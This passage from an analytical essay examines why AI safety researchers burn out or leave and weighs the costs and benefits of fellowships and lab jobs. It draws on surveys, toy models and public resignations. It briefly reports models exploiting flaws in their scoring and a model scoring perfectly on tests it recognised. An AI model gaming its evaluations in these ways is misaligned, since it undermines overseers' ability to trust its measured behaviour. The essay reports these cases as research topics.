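| Challenges at least moderately hurt their effectiveness | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

Very few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Most were functioning under strain, and the median respondent had six difficulties.

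The sample was small and self-selected, and it included people outside AI safety. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* puts it at about 80 people, with between 60 and 110 answering each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. Clearer Thinking recruited them through an open call that also covered climate change and global health. People who find their work distressing have more reason to answer a survey about distress. Even in a random sample of 80, the 45% figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

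Considering a change is also a much smaller step than making one, and the question combined leaving with cutting back. People who had already left such work were invited to respond, but the published results don't separate them from those who stayed. The survey therefore shows that strain is common among those who answered, but not how many people leave because of it.

Julian Hazell, who works on AI safety, drew the field's attention to the survey in an August post. He attributes the strain partly to the stress of trying to prevent a disaster while companies race ahead. Some of his readers suspected more ordinary causes, such as long hours and insecure jobs. In *Nature*'s 2020 survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns, close to the 45% in the survey Hazell discussed. Burnout among technology workers rose by 11 percentage points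 in a year, according to the 2026 survey by Lenny's Newsletter. Both comparisons are loose, but they suggest that AI safety could learn from how other professions deal with burnout.

The blog Clarity is Courage describes a case that links burnout more directly to departure. A participant in the Generator Residency, a summer programme at Constellation's office in Berkeley, arrived well connected and almost sure of making a major life change to work in AI safety. They soon burned out, returned to a more conventional path and gave up some of the safety work they had already been doing. Workload alone didn't seem to explain it. The resident already found it hard to separate work from private life, and colleagues, housemates and friends all talked about AI. The account is second-hand and anonymous, but it describes a kind of early loss that a fellowship's placement figures would miss.

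People who burn out don't always leave AI. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines for her health, said she wanted a more focused job, and took one in capabilities work at OpenAI.

### Changed beliefs

Mrinank Sharma is the closest to a known case of a safety researcher leaving AI altogether, but only his plans seem to be on public record. Elliott's *AI safety boss claims 'world is in peril'* quotes him as wanting to devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech". According to *Who is Mrinank Sharma?*, he hoped to study poetry, do more facilitation and community-building, return to the UK and withdraw from public view for a time.

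In his resignation letter, which the technology site VKTR reprinted, Sharma described AI as only one of several connected crises and wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. NE Herald's *Mrinank Sharma* points out that he mentioned neither burnout nor another job. He also did not cite a quarrel over a particular decision. He said he left because his view of what he should do with his life had changed, so better pay or more computing power would probably not have kept him.

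Most other public statements are about the best place to work on safety. In early February 2026, Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic, where he worked on safety, to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. He wrote that the risks were great and that there was "not much time". Joe Benton, equally worried, left Anthropic for METR to hold AI companies accountable from outside. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called on researchers to leave the frontier companies. People with the same fear about AI can choose either to join a lab or to leave one, so a change of employer is weak evidence about whether someone's view of the risk has changed.

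Some people presumably leave because they decide the danger is smaller than they had thought. None of the leavers discussed here said this, but people who leave for that reason have little cause to publish a letter. Others may lose confidence in themselves or in the community. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey wrote that the programme had made them feel they had no place in AI safety and had slowed their involvement, though they added that this wasn't only the programme's fault.

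### What might keep people

People in the field have proposed remedies for most of these causes, but nobody appears to have tested whether any remedy makes alignment researchers stay longer.

| Measure | Cause it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs and longer grants | Repeated applications, stress about money | Alumni's accounts, but no comparison of retention |
| Better management | Burnout, badly matched jobs | Residents' complaints, but no trial |
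| Higher pay | Offers from capabilities teams | METR pays well but has published no retention rate |
| Mental health support | Burnout | Reported gains in productivity, but no retention data |
| Selection for commitment | Changed beliefs, interest in money | No trial |

The case for permanent jobs and longer grants is the most convincing, because they would remove a known reason for leaving and give people time to finish difficult projects. MATS could test this cheaply with its own records, since its 2024 extension lasted four months and the current one lasts 6 to 12 months. It could follow both groups for two years after their funding ends to see whether the longer extension kept more people in the field. The comparison would be imperfect because the job market has also changed since 2024.

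Employers that MATS interviewed suggested other ways to make hiring easier. Mentors could give each fellow a structured evaluation that other organisations would trust, so that fellows didn't have to prove themselves again in every application. Some employers wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. Trials might help them find people they now overlook, but would add another short, uncertain job to careers that already have too many.

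Better management could help keep researchers in safety work. *Clarity is Courage* reports that several Generator residents said senior colleagues left expectations unclear and dropped tasks that weren't urgent. A new researcher who has to guess what her manager wants loses research time and may conclude that the field is badly run. People who come from well-managed companies are especially likely to notice. Training managers is cheap compared with training researchers, but managing well takes time from the same few experienced people who supervise newcomers.

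Fellowships and funders have an incentive to neglect keeping researchers. Clarity is Courage observes that it is easier to report another cohort of thirty people than one person who stayed effective for five years. Hazell similarly argues that funders who pay a lot to bring people in should also be willing to pay to keep them effective. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose ten of 100 experienced researchers would leave this year, and better management and longer contracts would keep five of them. If a newcomer does 40% as much useful research as an experienced person, those five are worth as much in the first year as 12 or 13 newcomers. The 40% is invented, but keeping people is the better investment unless newcomers are much cheaper or improve very quickly.

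**Mental health support.** Rethink Wellbeing, which runs group programmes based on cognitive behavioural therapy, estimates from its earlier groups that participants gained four to eight productive hours a week. That would be a large gain for a small cost, but the estimate comes from the provider itself, and the participants came from a broader community than AI safety. More productive hours also don't necessarily mean that researchers stay in safety work.

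**Higher pay.** *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) advises scientific institutions to build collaborative structures around a mission instead of chasing stars with enormous salaries. No nonprofit could match the largest offers. But most safety researchers aren't choosing between a mission and $30 million, and they may be able to afford to do safety work if it pays enough to raise a family in San Francisco or London. METR pays close to the labs' salaries, without equity, which seems sensible for organisations that can raise the money.

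### Would lower stipends select for commitment?

A programme that pays little might attract only people who care about the work. MATS has some evidence that many of its fellows don't join for the money. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. The stipend was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and MATS notes that alumni have often said they would have accepted less.

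Most respondents did not say they would have come unpaid. The survey reached only people who had accepted the stipend, so it missed anyone the amount had deterred. Being willing to live on savings for one summer is also weak evidence that someone would accept low pay for ten years.

Whether a low stipend improves retention depends on whom it deters. Suppose 100 equally able people apply for 30 places. Sixty are strongly committed and have a 90% chance of staying in safety work, while the other 40 have a 40% chance. Half of each group have enough savings to work unpaid.

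| Stipend | Who still applies | Fellows who stay, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to live on | All 100 | 21 |
| None, and it deters everyone who lacks savings or strong commitment | 30 committed people with savings | 27 |
| None, and it deters only those without savings | 30 committed and 20 less committed people | 21 |

Low pay works as its supporters hope in the second row, but in the third it only replaces poorer applicants with richer ones. Real applicants also differ in ability, and either kind of unpaid programme would lose some of the best applicants, including people with children or debts. MATS has far more applicants than places, so it doesn't need a low stipend to shorten its list.

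High pay can attract people who lack commitment to safety work, a risk Amodei reportedly worries about. Employers can look for commitment directly, for example by asking applicants what safety work they have done and why they chose it. These questions can favour people who know the community's vocabulary over experienced outsiders. Programmes could check whether the answers predict who stays in safety work by recording them at selection and comparing them with each fellow's job three years later.

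Until someone does, the safer policy is to pay enough that people without savings can take part, especially after the fellowship. A committed researcher may accept a low income for 12 weeks but may leave if it lasts for several years while she applies for one short grant after another.

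## How much does a move into capabilities work cost?

When an alignment researcher joins a pretraining team, she stops doing safety research, and she may also help powerful AI arrive sooner. Retention figures reflect only the lost research. The harm from speeding up AI could be far larger than that loss or close to zero, and most of the argument about whether fellowships do harm is about how large it is.

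Both losses depend on who else would fill each job. If her old team hires someone nearly as good, safety loses only the difference between them, plus whatever the new recruit would otherwise have done for safety. The pretraining team would have hired somebody else if she had declined, so she speeds up AI only to the extent that she is better than that person.

The researcher's lost work and the field's lost preparation time can both be roughly measured in researcher-years. If dangerous AI arrives a day sooner, the 750 people in technical safety work (the middle of the estimates) lose 750 days of research between them, or about two researcher-years. If a safety researcher spends a year on pretraining instead and brings dangerous AI forward by half a day, the field therefore loses about two researcher-years, one of her own work and one of everyone else's. This calculation leaves out the preparation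 time that governments and the public also lose.

### Kidd's estimate

By 2023, critics were warning that fellowships would add to the hype around AI and train people who ended up in capabilities work. Kidd (2023) replied on behalf of MATS in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. He estimated that one more median MATS fellow working on safety would offset five to ten more median capabilities researchers. He argued that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation, which he considered pointless, and that safety has more easy, valuable problems left to solve. Even if a cohort produced five capabilities researchers, which he thought very unlikely, by his estimate they would offset the work of at most one safety researcher.

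Kidd showed no calculation, and his point about image generation doesn't apply to the alumni the critics worry about, such as those who went into pretraining at Anthropic. Someone in that job probably does much more to bring dangerous AI closer than the median capabilities researcher does.

A later estimate is even more favourable to the fellowships. Asya Bergal, who funds such programmes at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, wrote the post *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). A commenter on it who refers to MATS graduates as "our alumni" thought that one median safety researcher probably offsets about 100 median capabilities researchers, though 10 wasn't a crazy figure. This estimate also came without a calculation.

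### Is the ratio the right measure?

Another commenter on Bergal's post defended fellowships with a hypothetical example. In it, 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a ratio of 10:1. If MATS sends 500 people to each side, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio improves to 7:1. On this measure, a fellowship does good even if it loses half its graduates to capabilities work.

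The ratio is the right measure under certain assumptions. Suppose dangerous AI requires 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work, and progress depends only on how many people do that work. The table shows what happens when a programme adds 1,000 people.

| People added | Capabilities researchers per safety researcher | Years until dangerous AI | Researcher-years of safety work before then |
|---|---|---|---|
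| None | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| 500 to safety, 500 to capabilities | 7.0 | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| 100 to safety, 900 to capabilities | 9.9 | 9.2 | 10,100 |

In the second row, AI arrives almost six months sooner, but safety researchers do 43% more work before then. On these assumptions, one extra safety researcher offsets about ten extra capabilities researchers, the top of Kidd's range, because capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one.

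In the last row, a programme that sends nine-tenths of its graduates into capabilities work still improves the ratio slightly, even though AI arrives ten months sooner. This is a weakness of the measure, because some preparation needs time more than people. Legislators have to pass laws, governments have to negotiate, and some experiments can't start until others have finished. A hundred extra safety researchers can't make up for losing ten months of that preparation. The ratio also ignores how computing power affects the pace of progress, and a better ratio may still not leave enough safety work to prevent a disaster.

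The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers can also change for reasons unrelated to fellowships. Kidd points out in *AI safety undervalues founders* that an influential memo in 2022 argued against rapid growth of the safety movement, and that frontier AI companies then grew two to three times larger each year. If the number of capabilities researchers doubles in a year while the number of safety researchers grows by 25%, a ratio of 10:1 becomes 16:1. The few dozen people whom fellowships have lost to capabilities work make little difference compared with growth on that scale. The safety movement couldn't have slowed the companies much by staying small.

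### The break-even rule

Comparing good and harm directly avoids some of these problems. Let v be the good that an average graduate does in safety work and h the harm that an average graduate does in capabilities work. If everyone else has no effect, a programme does net good when:

share in safety × v > share in capabilities × h

In the nine-fellowship dataset, about 80% of alumni were in safety work and 4.5% were in non-safety jobs at frontier labs. At that ratio, the break-even threshold is about 18, meaning each capabilities worker would have to do about 18 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good to cancel the benefit. With the less favourable figures of 75% and 10%, the threshold falls to 7.5. Kidd's estimate implies that a capabilities researcher does only a tenth to a fifth as much harm as a safety researcher does good, far below either threshold.

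For a field of 750 people, a harm of 18 means that each year of capabilities work brings dangerous AI forward by about nine days. If individual contributions simply add up, only about 40 people could have that effect at once, since together they would account for all of the world's progress. A typical recruit to a pretraining team isn't one of them. But the lost days come just before dangerous AI arrives, when the safety field may be much larger. If it has 7,500 people by then, bringing dangerous AI forward by less than one day per year of work would cause the same harm.

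An average can hide a few very harmful careers. One commenter on Bergal's post argued that, loosely speaking, earlier efforts to build up the safety community led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the labs are counted, the commenter wrote, those efforts have probably done more harm than good so far. In a hypothetical programme with 1,000 graduates, 800 work in safety and 45 in capabilities, and each of the 45 cancels out one safety researcher. The net gain is 755 safety researchers. If one of the 45 instead founds a lab that does as much harm as 1,000 safety researchers do good, the programme has a net loss of 244.

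Bergal replied that anyone who blames such efforts for the labs should also credit them with the movement that takes catastrophic risks seriously. She thinks that without either, the world would have reached the same dangers somewhat later but less prepared. She also expects new programmes to speed up AI much less than the early ones may have done, because so many people and so much money now go into AI anyway. Her second point is more convincing, because the companies' growth is documented, while nobody can observe what would have happened without the movement. Bergal is defending her own team's grants, which totalled more than $150 million in 2025.

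### What would the same people have done otherwise?

The break-even rule still credits a programme with everything its graduates do. Some would have worked in safety without it, and some would have gone into capabilities work. With this correction, a programme does net good when:

(share in safety − share in safety without it) × v > (share in capabilities − share in capabilities without it) × h

Nobody has measured what the same people would have done without the programme. The next table compares the outcomes of 80% and 4.5% with three invented alternatives.

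| Without the programme | Change in safety | Change in capabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in safety, 10% in capabilities | +20 points | −5.5 points | Good, however harmful capabilities work is |
| 75% in safety, 1% in capabilities | +5 points | +3.5 points | Good only if h is less than about 1.4 times v |
| 80% in safety, 2% in capabilities | None | +2.5 points | Harmful if capabilities work does any harm |

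The observed careers are the same in all three rows, but the threshold of 18 disappears in the first, falls to 1.4 in the second and falls to zero in the third. So knowing where graduates work isn't enough to tell whether a fellowship does good.

Kidd's defence of MATS roughly supports the first row. The median fellow in 2023 was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates, so he believed most would have worked in AI even without MATS. But in a separate comment, he said that without programmes like MATS, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Those people would be trying to do safety research anyway, which is closer to the third row. The two descriptions may be true of different fellows.

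Selecting for commitment has a similar double effect. In 2023 MATS advertised mainly within the safety community, required applicants to know the basics of the field, and paid much less than most fellows could have earned as industry interns. These barriers probably kept out people who would have used the programme as a route into capabilities work, but they probably also filled it with people who would have gone into safety work anyway.

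A programme in the third row can still do good by improving its fellows' research. If it makes each safety researcher 10% more useful, the gain is 8% of v per participant (80% × 10%). Losses to capabilities work would outweigh that gain only if a capabilities researcher did more than about three times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. For a programme whose applicants are already committed, the quality of the training matters more than the number of people it places.

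The main evidence that programmes change careers comes from a 2023 survey by Bergal's team. Unprompted, 60% of respondents listed a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the result to support its claim that the field would have grown much less without such efforts. But some respondents might have chosen the same careers without these influences. The survey also went to people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so it probably missed many people whom the same programmes had led into capabilities work.

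### When safety research itself speeds up AI

A researcher can advance capabilities without changing jobs. The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 for safety reasons, and it later helped turn language models into popular products. Christiano (2023) defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two months after ChatGPT launched.

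He mainly argues that researchers have to build the basic solution before they can work on the harder ones. He wanted to study how AI systems could help people judge work too complex for them to check alone, which first requires a way to train a model on human judgement. He also argues that companies would have developed the method anyway once they needed it, and that safety researchers are too few, and focus too little on speed, to account for much of AI's progress.

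Christiano "wildly" guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He puts the speedup he caused at a few tenths of a percent, or a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. For a safety field of 750 people, losing four days means losing about eight researcher-years, or two for each year he worked. If his guess is right, even someone that influential would be well below the threshold of 18.

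One commenter thought the effect was much larger, and estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, mostly because of human feedback. After he explained that his total was $200–500 billion a year, Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2–5%. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive.

| What sped up AI | Whose estimate | How much sooner | Cost to a field of 750 |
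|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | About 4 days | 8 researcher-years |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks | 14–58 researcher-years |
| The release of ChatGPT | The commenter | 8–16 weeks | 115–230 researcher-years |

The commenter cited Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had apparently been trained for a few months without human feedback. It behaved so badly that he didn't consider it a viable product. Others blamed its behavior on poor training data. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to a convenient interface and to the public's surprise at how good language models had already become. Nobody had released the same chatbot with and without human feedback, so they couldn't settle the question.

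Another commenter objected that Christiano's work made no difference if companies would have developed the method anyway. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most science. He is right, but the same is true of the harm, because bringing the method forward by a year also brings forward the products that use it. His defence therefore depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time. Christiano admits he made a serious mistake here by expecting some of the more advanced methods to work on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could have spent those years on methods that suited small models and lost little by waiting.

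Events since 2023 partly support both sides. Christiano expected that training on ratings would give researchers realistic failures to study, and models that exploit flaws in their scoring are now a central subject of alignment research. Critics feared that the method would hide problems by training models to appear well behaved. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on tests it had learned to recognise fits that fear, although Anthropic's experiment didn't establish that human feedback was the cause. The sums involved have also grown so much that a single $10 billion in 2023 now looks small, unless it set off the spending that followed. Anthropic alone now takes in more than $10 billion in a quarter.

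A count of researchers who stay in safety work would include Christiano's years at OpenAI with no deduction for harm. By his own figures, each of those years had to be worth more than two ordinary years of safety research to do net good. That is plausible for a method that so much later work depends on, but an ordinary project with the same side effect would have done net harm.

### Does safety work inside a frontier lab count in full?

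In an open letter in October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio told the companies' staff that "it is time for you to leave". He concedes that they have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argues that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that a responsible company, or the United States, has to win that race.

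Bengio offers an alternative. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. That makes leaving more practical for some people, though it also means Bengio is recruiting.

The most thorough published case for joining a lab is Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which came out 11 months before Bengio's letter and explains why he was taking a job on the design of Claude's character. He agrees with Bengio about the danger. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

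Carlsmith accepts that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the employer is doing. If a company does net harm, most of its staff probably do too. But a particular job can have the opposite effect, so he asks whether his own work would help rather than whether Anthropic does. He also thinks labs are unusually well placed to do useful work such as testing alignment methods on the newest models, setting standards for the industry and telling governments about dangers. He is wary of relying on Anthropic to do any of this if it would cripple the company commercially.

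He takes several objections seriously. Anthropic already employs a large share of the field's talent, and he admits he is adding to that concentration. Equity and colleagues' opinions could change his views without his noticing. He negotiated the freedom to publish on most subjects without the company's approval, and says he would have a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write as he wanted.

Bengio's evidence weakens the case for joining a lab to influence its leaders more than the case for doing research there. The race has continued despite years of pressure from safety staff, but it is still just as useful to learn how a frontier model behaves when it recognises a test. How much a researcher adds by doing this work depends on how easily the lab could replace them and what it does with the results.

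How much a researcher adds by joining a lab's safety team depends on who the lab would otherwise have hired. More people want to join these teams than the labs can hire, according to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, by a researcher who was about to join one. As an invented example, suppose access to frontier models makes a researcher's work worth 2 units a year inside a lab and 1 outside. If the next-best candidate would have produced 1.6, she adds only 0.4 by taking the job. She would do more good outside, provided nobody else would have done her work there. If the next-best candidate would have produced 0.5, she adds 1.5 and would do more good inside. The displaced candidate may also do useful work elsewhere, which makes the lab job look somewhat better.

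The same reasoning can't justify a mass departure. One researcher may be easy to replace, but if hundreds left together, the labs would soon run out of good candidates. Benton writes that many of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies feel trapped in a race, because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Bengio addressed his letter to all of them, so its effect depends on whether a sudden loss of safety staff would make companies slow down or only make them more careless.

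A lab may also respond to safety research by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation. Suppose it releases only models that it believes have less than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If its alignment team halves the danger of any given model, the lab can release a more powerful one that brings the risk back to 1%. Customers get a better product, but the risk of disaster is no lower than before. *Notes on risk compensation* presents a mathematical model in which this response can cancel some or all of the safety benefit, or even increase the overall risk.

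The effect occurs only if safety concerns were holding the lab back. If competition determines the release date regardless of test results, better alignment research makes the released model safer and keeps its full value. Safety research may therefore lose more of its value at a cautious lab than at a reckless one, provided the reckless lab uses it.

The loss from such a move also depends on Anthropic's plans. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers that the company intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead over rivals to pause for alignment research. On that plan, experienced alignment researchers inside the company would be most valuable during the pause. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, which would leave them very little time.

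Staff can also use their position to speak publicly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Their signatures carry weight because they work at the labs, but they asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown.

Leaving can also attract attention. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that his statement had more than 115 million views. Unlike earlier warnings of this kind, it had public support from key safety staff still at the company, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment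 team there, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss because people like Hubinger had stayed and could confirm it.

### Moves from capabilities into safety

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, not safety, at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left two months before his equity vested. His resignation took an experienced person out of capabilities work, at least for a time, but there is no evidence that he has joined a safety organisation. Unless he does, the only research benefit is whatever progress Anthropic loses in replacing him.

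Bengio moved fully from capabilities work to safety. He spent decades on deep learning, the approach behind today's AI, and now writes that he ignored warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. ChatGPT convinced him that AI was much more advanced than he had assumed, and he decided to devote himself to reducing its risks. The safety field gained a senior scientist without having to train him through a fellowship.

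Nobody appears to have counted moves from capabilities work into safety, so the estimate that 4% to 10% of fellowship graduates work on capabilities covers only movement out of safety. Some of these graduates may be more likely to switch to safety because a fellowship taught them about the risks. Others may use what they learned in the fellowship to build stronger models.

Some departures may be temporary. Kidd's 2023 defence counts alumni who go into industry as successes if they gain skills that later get them alignment jobs. Suppose a researcher spends three years on pretraining, then returns to safety and is 30% more productive for ten years. Her extra output makes up for the three years of safety work she missed. But if she also brought AI forward by half a day in each year she worked on pretraining, the field is still about three researcher-years behind. And if AI systems take over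 her research five years after she returns, she will have made up only half the time she missed.
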